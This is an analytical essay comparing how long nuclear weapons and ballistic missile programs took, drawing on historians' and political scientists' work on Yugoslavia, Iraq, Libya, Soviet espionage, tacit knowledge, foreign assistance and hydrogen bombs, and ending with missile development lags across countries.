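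Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, used archives and interviews to study Yugoslavia's nuclear program. Of the seven men who led the country's three nuclear institutes in the program's first decade, six had resigned by 1961 and four had left the country, mostly after political infighting. Tito's secret police chief, Aleksandar Ranković, who ran the commission overseeing the institutes, replaced all three directors around 1958. The new director in Ljubljana, a disciplinarian with no scientific training, refused to let the physicist Bogdan Povh attend even foreign conferences. Povh had never thought of emigrating, but he slipped out to Germany on a tourist visa.

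The project also spent money badly. In 1961, a French visitor to Vinča, the main institute, reported that staff had bought equipment because it was new, without a coherent plan. The government built a huge uranium mine and mill at Kalna that produced very little uranium and closed in 1966, three years after opening.

Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, a few weeks after India's test. Ivo Slaus, a physicist who attended the meeting, thought the order was either megalomania or a bluff. He and his colleagues agreed to take part, but less than a month later he left for a research post in Washington that he had arranged long before. The project made essentially no progress before Tito died in 1980.

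Others think Yugoslavia changed its mind. Miljkovic's dissertation, *Tito's Proliferation Puzzle* (2022), found that the country had mastered the most sensitive technologies by the mid-1960s and dismantled the program after ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. It identifies security concerns as the strongest reason both for wanting the bomb and for giving it up. A Wilson Center blog adds that most of this technology was still on an experimental scale. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Tito's Nuclear Legacy*, whose authors include two participants in the Yugoslav programs, describes secret work that continued for many years after Yugoslavia joined the treaty.

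The order of events supports Hymans for the early years. Senior scientists were leaving while budgets were still growing, so a lack of money cannot explain their departure. The evidence for later years is less clear. In 1961 an order from the top, apparently from Tito, stopped discussion of a reactor to make bomb-grade plutonium, and in 1966 the government halved the nuclear budget. Scientists then left in large numbers, and by 1968 a fifth of Vinča's scientific staff were working abroad. They may have left because the leaders had lost interest. Hymans replies that leaders often lose interest because a program is going badly, which is plausible here but hard to prove.

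After the Second World War, President Juan Perón of Argentina recruited scientists from Nazi Germany and put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of his new nuclear program. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. The claim drew ridicule abroad, and Perón realized that he had trusted a fraud. Hibbs notes that Perón had alienated Argentina's scientific establishment, the people best able to warn him.

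The Argentine case fits the idea that rulers who sideline professionals make bad technical decisions. But it offers little evidence about how long a bomb takes to build, since Hymans does not count Argentina as having had a weapons project. Kampani considers it a poor example of neo-patrimonial rule and thinks it mainly shows the value of scientific institutions that can check a newcomer's claims.

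### Iraq and Libya: too little oversight

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, studied the Iraqi and Libyan programs through archives, fieldwork and interviews with scientists and officials (Wilson Center, *Unclear Physics*). Like Hymans, she blames weak states for the programs' failure. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (War on the Rocks), she argues that personalist dictators weaken institutions to keep power for themselves, which leaves them without the means to plan, carry out and review a complex technical project.

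But Braut-Hegghammer found that scientists in Iraq and Libya ran their programs without interference most of the time. Neither Saddam nor Libya's Muammar Gaddafi knew any nuclear science, and their scientists passed on only selected information. In 1985, Iraq's leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another government agency, and Saddam responded by putting that agency's head, Hussein Kamel, in charge of the bomb project.

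Hymans argues that Kamel's takeover wrecked a project that had been making progress, but Braut-Hegghammer argues that the takeover happened because the project was already failing, and that work then began to improve. Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. He threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never did. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990.

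Kampani also doubts that political interference explains Iraq's early failure. Saddam left the scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames Jafar, who insisted on an unproven design for the electromagnetic separation equipment, kept teams from sharing information and restricted contact between specialists. Scientists can evidently run a laboratory in an authoritarian way without direction from politicians. Hymans replies that Saddam always coerced the scientists, though the pressure became severe only under Kamel.

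Iraq's lack of weapons-grade uranium in 1991 fits both accounts, so they differ mainly over what would have happened next. Iraq was slow even if Braut-Hegghammer is right, because a bomb in 1995 would have come thirteen years after the start date Hymans uses, almost twice the average time for projects that began before 1970.

The lack of oversight was more obvious in Libya. Its scientists often did not come to work, and the regime had so few that it could not easily dismiss them. It hired Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during a conflict between the two countries in 1977 and apparently won better conditions. Laboratory equipment broke and nobody could repair it. Staff left other equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage it, and sand clogged the research reactor's pipes. Hymans reports that after Gaddafi gave up the program in 2003, inspectors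 found much of the imported nuclear equipment still in its packing crates.

These findings suggest that freedom from political interference speeds up a project only if somebody competent is checking the work. Political leaders are generalists who cannot judge a physicist's promises. Kampani argues that in most fields scientific institutions separate good work from bad for them, but a secret weapons program sits outside many of these institutions. Stalin's physicists had both freedom and scrutiny. The historian David Holloway, whom Hymans quotes, found that the physics community kept its autonomy inside the administrative system that ran the Soviet project. Iraq's scientists had a fair amount of freedom before 1987, but no comparable community to challenge their claims.

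### Pakistan, North Korea and the difficulty of classifying states

Pakistan and North Korea both built nuclear weapons, although Hymans classes them as neo-patrimonial states. Generals ruled Pakistan for much of its project, and the Kim family ruled North Korea throughout. Weak institutions therefore do not make a bomb impossible, but Hymans claims only that they make a project slower and more likely to fail. By his dates, these were the two slowest successful projects.

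North Korea also had trouble with steps that outsiders thought were easy. American intelligence agencies believed that it had one or two weapons by the 1990s, but its first test, in 2006, largely failed, and Hymans says that the second, in 2009, did not work properly either. Still, North Korea has tested four more devices since then, and the last, in 2017, was far more powerful than the first.

Grouping states by quality of government seems to support Hymans. In the roundtable, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann names ten states on Hymans's list that scored low on an index of government capacity. Hymans uses this index as a rough measure of legal-rational institutions. The first row of the table combines those scores with Hymans's dates. Each of the other rows reclassifies one disputed state. Fuhrmann considers the Soviet Union to have been neo-patrimonial when it built its bomb, and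 Hymans considers India legal-rational despite its low score.

| Classification | Neo-patrimonial: bombs built | Average years to a bomb | Other states: bombs built | Average years to a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By index score | 4 of 10 | 16.5 | 6 of 7 | 6.5 |
| Soviet Union counted as neo-patrimonial | 5 of 11 | 14 | 5 of 6 | 7 |
| India counted as legal-rational | 3 of 9 | 19 | 7 of 8 | 7 |

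Under every classification, neo-patrimonial states took at least twice as long as other states and succeeded less often. But most of them also started late. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, including the two in low-scoring states, China and India. Of the ten that began later, eight were in low-scoring states. Two of those eight succeeded, as did one of the other two. We therefore can't use the index to separate the effect of bad government from that of starting late.

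A researcher who knows the outcome could also be drawn towards convenient classifications in the table. Moving India, a success, out of the neo-patrimonial group makes the theory look stronger, as does attributing China's success to a legal-rational faction inside a neo-patrimonial state. Hymans has independent grounds for both judgments, including the work of specialists on each country, but admits that his method is hard for others to repeat and that the index is very crude. The index ranks the United States below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel, although the American project was the fastest.

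A better check would be to classify a state's institutions before knowing whether its project succeeds. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer both did this for Iran, and they disagreed about the quality of its institutions. Hymans described a politicized, authoritarian management culture that would probably keep progress slow. Braut-Hegghammer called Iran a strong state that was much more likely than Saudi Arabia to get the bomb.

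### Other explanations for slow projects

Some projects may have been slow because leaders did not want the bomb badly enough. Fuhrmann thinks the Second World War helps explain the speed of the American project, and that Brazil had less reason to hurry as its security improved. Hymans answers that his list includes only states that had committed to building a bomb. He also argues that enthusiasm can do harm, since Mao's great interest both helped and hurt the Chinese program. But commitment can still vary a good deal among states that have formally decided to go ahead, so Hymans's reply does not refute Fuhrmann's examples.

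Sanctions and export controls can slow a project by denying it equipment. They were weak when the slowdown began, and they can't be the main reason for failure in Libya, which bought widely on the black market, or in Yugoslavia, which received its equipment openly. Their role in Iraq is less clear. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Kamel's foreign purchases helped the project advance, then the earlier lack of foreign equipment had delayed it, although much of that was due to Saddam's own rule against seeking help.

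The effect of military strikes also varies. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree that Israel's 1981 attack made Saddam more determined to get the bomb, though only Hymans thinks it sped up technical progress. Hymans reports that American bombs mostly missed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, but that an Israeli raid in 2007 apparently set Syria's project back significantly. A strike on a single half-built reactor may delay a state by years if it has no other route to fissile material, and by much less if it has several.

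Kampani also points to Iraq's shortage of skilled people and weak industry, which would have held back even a well-managed project. He asks why, if bad institutions ruin complex projects in general, the same government managed to produce ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Hymans agrees that researchers should compare different technologies within one country, but does not explain why Iraq succeeded with missiles.

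Fuhrmann concludes that the case studies show that management matters, but not how much it matters compared with other factors. Hymans agrees that measuring this is the next task. Until someone does, the best evidence that management has an effect comes from changes within a single program, such as China's before and after 1966, when the country's politics changed much more than its wealth and industry.

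### Signs of a badly run project

The case histories contain several warning signs that a project is wasting time. Most of them cause delays in an obvious way, for example by driving out experienced people or making a team start again.

| Sign | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purges of experts | Iraq jailed scientists before 1981; Yugoslavia replaced all three institute directors around 1958 | Experience lost, and more departures |
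| Unrealistic deadlines | Kamel allowed 45 days for Iraq's first working centrifuge | A cracked rotor |
| Duplicated projects | Competing Iraqi teams repeated finished work | Skilled people wasted |
| Sudden changes of method | Iraq dropped magnets for centrifuges in 1987 | Earlier work lost most of its value |
| Prestige purchases | Yugoslavia's uranium complex at Kalna; unused equipment in Libya | High spending, little output |
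| False or selective reporting | Iraqi scientists hid from Saddam that they would miss their 1990 target | Problems found years late |
| Experts nobody has checked | Perón's trust in Richter | A fraudulent breakthrough |

None of these is proof of failure by itself. Parallel projects can be a sensible precaution in case one fails, as when the United States worked on uranium and plutonium bombs at the same time. In Iraq, by contrast, the duplication came from scientists competing for Kamel's favor. China had violent political purges and still built a bomb, apparently because Nie kept much of the turmoil out of the laboratories.

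Some signs are also much easier to see from outside than others. Foreign colleagues notice when scientists emigrate, and suppliers know what a country has bought. False reporting is the hardest to detect because the people responsible hide it from their own government. The details from Iraq came out only after the project had ended.

Analysts who ignore how well a state manages its nuclear project may predict a bomb too early. According to Hymans, most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s were that Iran would have nuclear weapons by 2000, and later estimates moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. Iran did not have a bomb by any of those dates. Poor management may be one reason, but Iran may also have chosen to stop short of a weapon, and foreign sabotage damaged some of its centrifuges in 2010.

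## Espionage, foreign help and hands-on skill in nuclear programs

American forecasts overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb, whereas forecasts for Iran had underestimated it. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb program, the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need about twenty years. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949.

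Groves did not know how much Soviet spies had taken from his project. A follower can gain four things from a leader. The first is proof that the goal is possible, which removes the risk of spending a fortune on something that cannot work. The second is the general route, meaning which methods worked and which a newcomer can skip. The third is detailed designs, with materials and dimensions. The fourth, and the hardest to obtain, is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing a job and cannot fully write down. The Soviet Union got the first three from the United States and Britain, but had to develop the skills itself.

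### What the spies passed on

The philosopher Toby Ord compares the wartime atomic programs of five powers in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The table is based on his list of Soviet intelligence successes.

| Date | What the Soviets learned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | Summary of the MAUD report, a secret British study of how to build a bomb | John Cairncross, a British minister's private secretary |
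| Early 1942 | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb | Several spies |
| March 1943 | Reactors can run on natural uranium and make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb | Probably Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British program |
| September 1945 | Details of the explosive lenses and the initiator, which starts the chain reaction | David Greenglass, a machinist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory |
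| October 1945 | Very detailed information on the plutonium bomb | Fuchs, by then at Los Alamos |

Soviet physicists had mistakenly considered only reactors in which uranium is mixed evenly with a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. In 1940 they worked out that such a reactor needs enriched uranium, which they could not make. When they learned in March 1943 that Western reactors used natural uranium, they considered uneven arrangements and almost immediately found one that worked, with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator.

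The Soviets also learned about plutonium from spies. An American team had published a paper in 1940 on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, but the Soviets noticed it only three years later, once they knew what to look for.

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, reviewed about 3,000 pages of intelligence in one batch in 1944, and the total eventually reached about 10,000. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, took charge of the project in August 1945. Soviet scientists repeatedly checked the documents because they could have been American disinformation. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, had independently supplied the plutonium bomb's design. According to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, having two sources gave the Soviets more confidence in the design.

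### Why the copy took four years

In the second half of 1945, Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's documents. They had already started their own design but decided that copying the American one was safer. The project's leaders thought they might be executed if the first test failed. Stalin also wanted to follow the American path because he believed it was the fastest and most reliable.

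The Soviet copy of the American bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, according to a chapter by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the design laboratory, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. His team struggled to cast large, even blocks of high explosive and to set them off at the same instant. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

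To build the plutonium bomb, the Soviets needed uranium as well as a design. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The Soviets had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943, and a graphite reactor needs about 50. Kurchatov estimated that uranium captured in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. The Soviets copied the plutonium bomb, though it was more complicated than the gun-type uranium bomb, because they could get the material for it sooner. Low-grade ore was good enough for making plutonium, but using it to separate uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive.

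The first Soviet production reactor started in June 1948, and the first bomb test followed fourteen months later. Fuchs had delivered his detailed description of the design in October 1945, so the Soviets had the design well before they had the plutonium. Getting the drawings a year earlier would probably not have made the test much earlier.

### How much time the spying saved

According to Ord, the usual estimate is that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes puts the saving at two years, mainly because the Soviets heard about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies a saving of two or three years. Michael Gordin questions whether espionage saved any time, because the Soviets put so much work into checking what the spies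 sent.

These historians disagree partly because they compare what happened with different imagined histories. Rhodes compares it with a Soviet Union that learned about plutonium when the Americans made it public, about 29 months later. But the Soviet project had only about 20 scientists in 1943 and hardly any uranium, so it could not have used all of those months productively. Holloway adds that espionage would have helped more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during the war. Gordin focuses more on the work of verification. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* favors two to three years because checking a design is easier than inventing one, but acknowledges that Holloway's figure looks like an informed guess.

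One to two years seems the most defensible estimate of the time espionage saved the Soviets, because the most valuable information concerned plutonium and wartime shortages limited how quickly they could act on it. Gordin accepts that the spying removed a lot of uncertainty even if it saved no time. A project with a proven design is less likely to lose years to an unnoticed mistake.

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programs between two months and two years after each breakthrough, and suspects that an AI laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would do no better.

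### What followers could learn without spies

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most important secret, that an atomic bomb could be built at a cost a government could afford. Until then, no government could be sure of this. Ord compares the decision to pursue one to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay, because a government that spends too little loses its money and gets no weapon. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top-priority program. Britain's 1952 test had a similar effect in France, where many had thought that only a superpower could build a bomb.

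The US government published the general route to a bomb within days of bombing Nagasaki, in an official history of the Manhattan Project called the Smyth Report. It covered the separation of uranium, the design of reactors and the production of plutonium, but left out implosion. The Soviets used the report to train thousands of engineers. They also compared its first two versions, noticed that the Americans had removed a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down, and concluded that the problem was important.

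Knowing which kind of bomb works saves money as well as time. The Americans pursued uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel because they didn't know which would work. By Ord's figures, the uranium complex at Oak Ridge took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget and the plutonium plant at Hanford 20 percent. A follower that knew plutonium worked could put off most of the more expensive uranium work, and the Soviets concentrated on plutonium first.

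Groves commissioned the Smyth Report partly because he thought the valuable secrets were the advanced technical details. His critics thought an outline of the program would save a rival more time, and Gordin considers them closer to the truth. Groves's belief may help explain why he expected the Soviets to take so long. Western control of good uranium ore also made a long delay look plausible, but low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control for long. The CIA's estimates were much closer. Its earliest date was off by less than a year, and its most probable date by nearly four years.

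Scientists had underestimated the cost of their own side's work. The MAUD report estimated that a plant able to supply ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, while the American plants cost at least $870 million.

### The skill that documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi studied how much tacit knowledge matters in weapons design, using the history of Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, and the records of later programs.

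The founders of Los Alamos expected the design work to be easy once they had the fissile material. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many were solving practical problems, such as how to melt plutonium without contaminating it.

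Decades later, American weapons designers still considered their work partly an art. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer programs left out important physics, and that a prediction within 25 percent of a bomb's measured power was pretty good. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee said that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer tried to write everything down in a secret textbook but found that he couldn't.

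MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that these designers had a motive to stress experience, since the need for it was an argument against a ban on nuclear tests. But laboratory staff who supported a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered, as did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to prefer explicit methods. However, the designers had worked mostly on compact, sophisticated weapons, and a crude bomb leaves more room for error.

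Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, comes closest to a test of design skill alone, because it could draw on existing stocks of fissile material. It opened in September 1952, and its staff could read the Los Alamos documents. Its first two bombs, in 1953, both fizzled. Its first successful test came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. But its designers had deliberately tried a new material in the failed bombs, uranium hydride instead of metal, so the failures do not show that copying from documents would have failed.

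Britain tried to copy the American bomb, and more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they helped write a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because he remembered so much of what he had stolen for the Soviets. Even so, the British bomb took five years. Nobody on the team knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode, and they had to fill gaps between the explosive blocks with adhesive tape. They also changed the design because they feared the American version could go off accidentally during assembly in flight.

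The British had more direct experience than the Soviets but took a year longer to make their copy. They spent less on producing fissile material, and other parts of government were reluctant to release skilled staff. Tacit knowledge therefore cannot have been the main factor in when either country finished its bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi say the histories cannot be used to estimate how many months weapons design takes, because almost every program had to produce its fissile material at the same time.

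By their account, the first tests of the Soviet, British, French, Chinese and Indian programs all worked, although most of these programs had to reinvent the necessary skill for themselves. This is some evidence against their argument, because those successes would be surprising if most of that skill could only pass from person to person.

In the Nth Country Experiment at Livermore, the US government asked three physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that they succeeded, but the experiment did not require them to make the plutonium core or cast the explosives needed to build it.

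By 1991 Iraq could buy equipment that earlier nuclear programs had to invent, and it acquired vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and a press suitable for making explosive lenses. It still lacked skilled people, and after at least five designs its scientists had not tested a complete implosion system. The core they were considering was so close to a chain reaction that an accidental knock might have set it off. Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of hands-on experience probably won't stop a program, but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

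### Does help from other governments speed up a program?

Some followers receive help openly from a government instead of stealing secrets. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig counted three kinds of assistance as "sensitive": help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, and help with plants that could produce such material. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), he used a hazard model of 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate how this help changed a state's yearly chance of getting nuclear weapons.

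Sensitive assistance raised that chance by 711 percent, or about eightfold. Among the 18 states with weapons programs, the increase was 338 percent, or a little over fourfold. The second figure is more relevant to speed because it leaves out countries that were not trying, but its standard error implies that the true effect could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 17 times. Kroenig also compared recipients with otherwise similar states and found a larger effect, of more than 1,200 percent.

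These estimates rest on few cases. Nine states acquired weapons in the period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. Nine other states received it but had not built a bomb by 2000, although North Korea did so later. Kroenig found the same result after removing China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time. The Soviet Union and Britain count as unaided, though Soviet spies and British scientists worked at Los Alamos.

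Help that raises a project's chance of success does not necessarily make it faster. By Hymans's dates, the three aided states took 14 years on average, while the six unaided states averaged less than six. This does not show that help slowed projects down, because weaker states are more likely to need it. The unaided group included industrial powers such as the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France.

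In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France built it a large reactor and a plant to extract plutonium, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel could assemble a bomb by 1967. The Soviet Union gave China parts for its enrichment and plutonium plants, but it broke a promise to supply a prototype bomb and withdrew its experts in 1960. The two weapons designers among them had told the Chinese little, although the Chinese recovered useful data on implosion from papers the designers had shredded. China tested a bomb in 1964.

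According to Kroenig, Alexander Montgomery argued earlier that states receiving help will still struggle without the tacit knowledge that comes from long experience of making weapons. Kroenig agrees that this knowledge matters but argues that suppliers can provide it by sending people. Chinese technicians, for example, stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they were helping with was working.

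Pakistan also received a bomb design from China and, according to news reports, enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Kroenig thinks Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing an implosion bomb alone, while Dennis thinks the gift hardly sped up Pakistan's program. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that Pakistan needed several years to master implosion even with a proven design. But Koch's chronology lists a Pakistani detonation of a device without weapons-grade material in 1983, about a year after the reported gift. Either the design helped more than Dennis thinks, or Pakistan's own work was already well advanced.

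Hymans argues that a badly run project gains little from foreign help and may even suffer from it, but he told The Diplomat in an interview that a well-run project can gain a great deal. He also gave another reason why foreign contacts held Yugoslavia back. Its scientists feared losing the connections they had made through civilian programs if they were exposed as weapons-makers, and their reluctance helped to stall the project.

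Hymans cites the American project as one that benefited from foreign help, and Ord's account supports him. For two years American scientists had not considered using fast neutrons in a uranium bomb, although a bomb that relies on slow neutrons blows itself apart before much of the uranium reacts. British scientists told them about the problem and its solution. Yet when Britain sent the MAUD report, Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed it away without showing it to the other scientists. The information became useful only after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to ask why nobody had answered, and told Ernest Lawrence, who pressed for action in Washington.

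Civilian nuclear cooperation may matter too. *Spreading Temptation*, an analysis of more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs and to complete a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Koch, however, found that such agreements had no clear effect on starting or accelerating a program, so the evidence on civilian help is weaker than the evidence on sensitive help.

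### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had worked for the European enrichment company URENCO, brought knowledge of centrifuges home to Pakistan's program. With his help, Pakistan passed sensitive technology between 1987 and 2002 to Iran, Libya and North Korea, whose programs had varying success.

Libya received the most complete package, including a weapon design, and Khan apparently promised it a ready-to-run production system. Libya still had no bomb when it gave up its program in 2003. Iran built working centrifuges, and Kroenig cites a 2007 American intelligence estimate that it might be able to make nuclear weapons as early as 2009, largely because of Pakistani help. By 2012 Iran had enriched uranium to only 20 percent, perhaps by choice, while bombs need about 90 percent.

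North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, nine years after the first Pakistani help that Kroenig lists. But according to The Diplomat, experts believe its first two tests used plutonium, so centrifuges from Pakistan would not have supplied the material for them. The centrifuges could have given North Korea a second route to a bomb.

None of the three cases shows a clear time saving. Centrifuge technology is useful only to a state that can run thousands of machines reliably, and Libya could not keep its laboratory equipment working.

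### From fission bombs to hydrogen bombs

A hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion, which can release many times more energy. All five early nuclear states built hydrogen bombs after their first fission bomb. The table uses Ord's dates.

| State | First fission bomb | First hydrogen bomb | Years between | Lag behind US, fission | Lag behind US, hydrogen |
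|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 | – | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 | 19 | 15 |

The Soviet date is disputable because the 1953 device got most of its energy from fission. The Soviet Union tested its first true fusion bomb in 1955, six years after its first fission test and three years behind the United States. China's figure is rounded up from less than three years.

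Three of the four followers made the step to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. American scientists had lost time on an early design that relied mainly on heat to start fusion. In 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller proposed using the fission explosion to compress the fuel as well, and the United States tested the design the next year. Later programs knew from the start that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

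Tacit knowledge may also matter less for this step. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said they understood the fusion part of a bomb better than the fission part, because its materials behave more simply at extreme temperatures and pressures. All five states already had fissile material, trained staff and testing experience, so the table shows how quickly successful programs took a second step and is a poor guide to how long a newcomer would need.

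France took eight years to get from its first fission test to a hydrogen bomb, even though three other countries had built one before that test, so knowing that something is possible does not guarantee doing it quickly. China's first bomb used enriched uranium, made with the help of Soviet plans and parts, while France concentrated on plutonium. This may have given China a better choice of materials, but China also had scientists whom General Nie had shielded from political interference, and it is not possible to tell from the dates alone which mattered more.

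## How long missile programs took, and why

Missile programs are the closest that weapons history comes to a moving frontier. After its first missile, a country still has several big steps to take, and the leading countries keep adding new ones while it works. Nuclear programs have only one more big step after the first bomb, the hydrogen bomb. Some missile goals are fixed thresholds, though, such as the range needed to reach a given city.

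A ballistic missile fires its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts to its target. Short-range missiles such as the Soviet Scud need only one stage. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which flies more than 5,500 kilometers, usually needs two or three stages that drop away as they burn out, and a heat shield for the warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Accuracy depends mainly on the guidance system, because a tiny error in speed when the engines stop can make the warhead miss by several kilometers.

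Crews can launch a solid-fuel missile within minutes because the fuel is stored inside it. They had to fill most early liquid-fuel missiles before launch, which gave an enemy time to attack. But large solid-fuel motors are hard to make, since a crack in the fuel can destroy the missile. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile hit several places, but they need small warheads and a final stage that aims each one. Defenders can also move the frontier. Delory and Maitre (2025) point out in *The Growing Appeal of Missiles* that simple short-range missiles can lose their relevance as missile defenses spread.

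### The lag at each step

The table gives the year in which each country reached four of these steps, with its lag behind the leader in brackets. It leaves out accuracy, which improves gradually and so has no clear date. The first three columns use the first successful flight, as usually dated in histories of the programs. The last column uses entry into service for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and the first reported test for the others.

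| State | Range over 1,000 km | ICBM | Solid-fuel ICBM | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1953 (first) | 1957 (first) | 1966 (5 years) | 1975 (5) |
| United States | 1957 (4) | 1958 (1) | 1961 (first) | 1970 (first) |
| China | 1964 (11) | 1980 (23) | 1999 (38) | 2015 (45) |
| India | 1989 (36) | 2012 (55) | 2012 (51) | 2024 (54) |
| North Korea | 1993 (40) | 2017 (60) | 2023 (62) | 2024, disputed (54) |
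| Pakistan | 1998 (45) | – | – | 2017, claimed (47) |
| Iran | 2000 (47) | – | – | – |

China's lag grew at every step, from 11 years to 45, even though its missiles kept improving. Going from a 1,000-kilometer missile to an ICBM took the Soviet Union four years, China 16, India 23 and North Korea 24. These intervals do not depend on when each program started, so they avoid the disputes over start dates in the nuclear record. They give little sign that latecomers move faster. The exception is North Korea's move from its first ICBM to a solid-fuel one, which took six years, compared with nine for the Soviet Union and 19 for China.

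Some of the long lags reflect choice. Pakistan has had little use for an ICBM because it borders its main adversary. India's Agni-5 has a range of about 5,000 kilometers, which is just short of the usual definition of an ICBM but enough to reach China.

The United States usually led in nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union was first to fly an ICBM successfully, in August 1957, after failures earlier that summer. The United States matched it fifteen months later, on 28 November 1958. The Americans had bombers at bases within reach of Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union had no such bases near the United States, so the Americans had less need of an ICBM in the early 1950s. They gave theirs top priority only once they expected lighter hydrogen warheads. The Soviet lead was short-lived, since the United States was first with both solid-fuel ICBMs and MIRVs.

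### What the statistics cover

There is much less quantitative research on missiles than on nuclear weapons, especially on how long programs took. *Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Barkley 2008) used data on 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 to estimate a country's chance of procuring ballistic missiles. The chance rose with the number of bordering states that had them. International controls on missile exports lowered it, but not by enough to offset the effect of neighbors with missiles. These results concern which countries get missiles, which they can do by buying them, rather than how long countries take to build them.

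*Climbing the Ladder*, a study of land-attack cruise missiles from 1991 to 2015, addresses progress more directly. Its model first accounts for which countries have these missiles at all, which deals with part of the selection problem, and then for why some countries' missiles are more sophisticated. Insecure countries and those with expertise from related technologies tended to have better missiles.

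Rockets that launch satellites share much of their technology with long-range missiles. The Secure World Foundation found that security concerns often drove the early space programs, and that in some regions a stable government, democratic or not, was important for starting and sustaining a program.

None of these studies measures how long a program took. A list like Hymans's would be difficult to compile for missiles because a program may start from imported Scuds, a research rocket or a satellite launcher, and has no clear end. India, for example, received a French research rocket in 1964 and began its own rocket program in the 1980s. The evidence on causes therefore comes mostly from individual cases.

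### China after Soviet help ended

The Soviet Union supplied China with R-2 missiles, which descended from Germany's wartime V-2, and then withdrew its experts in August 1960. China flew a copy of the R-2 that November. The copy must have been nearly ready when the experts left, so its flight is weak evidence of how China coped without them. The longer-range DF-2 is better evidence. It failed in March 1962 and flew successfully in June 1964.

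China reached this step within four years despite losing Soviet help. Later steps took longer, even as the country trained its own engineers, so the loss of Soviet help was probably not the main cause of its delays. China's first ICBM, the DF-5, first flew in 1971 but did not complete a full-range test until 1980. The Cultural Revolution, which Hymans blames for stalling the nuclear program, covered much of that time. But political turmoil cannot explain all of the delay, because the solid-fuel DF-31A entered service only in 2007, after more than two decades of development.

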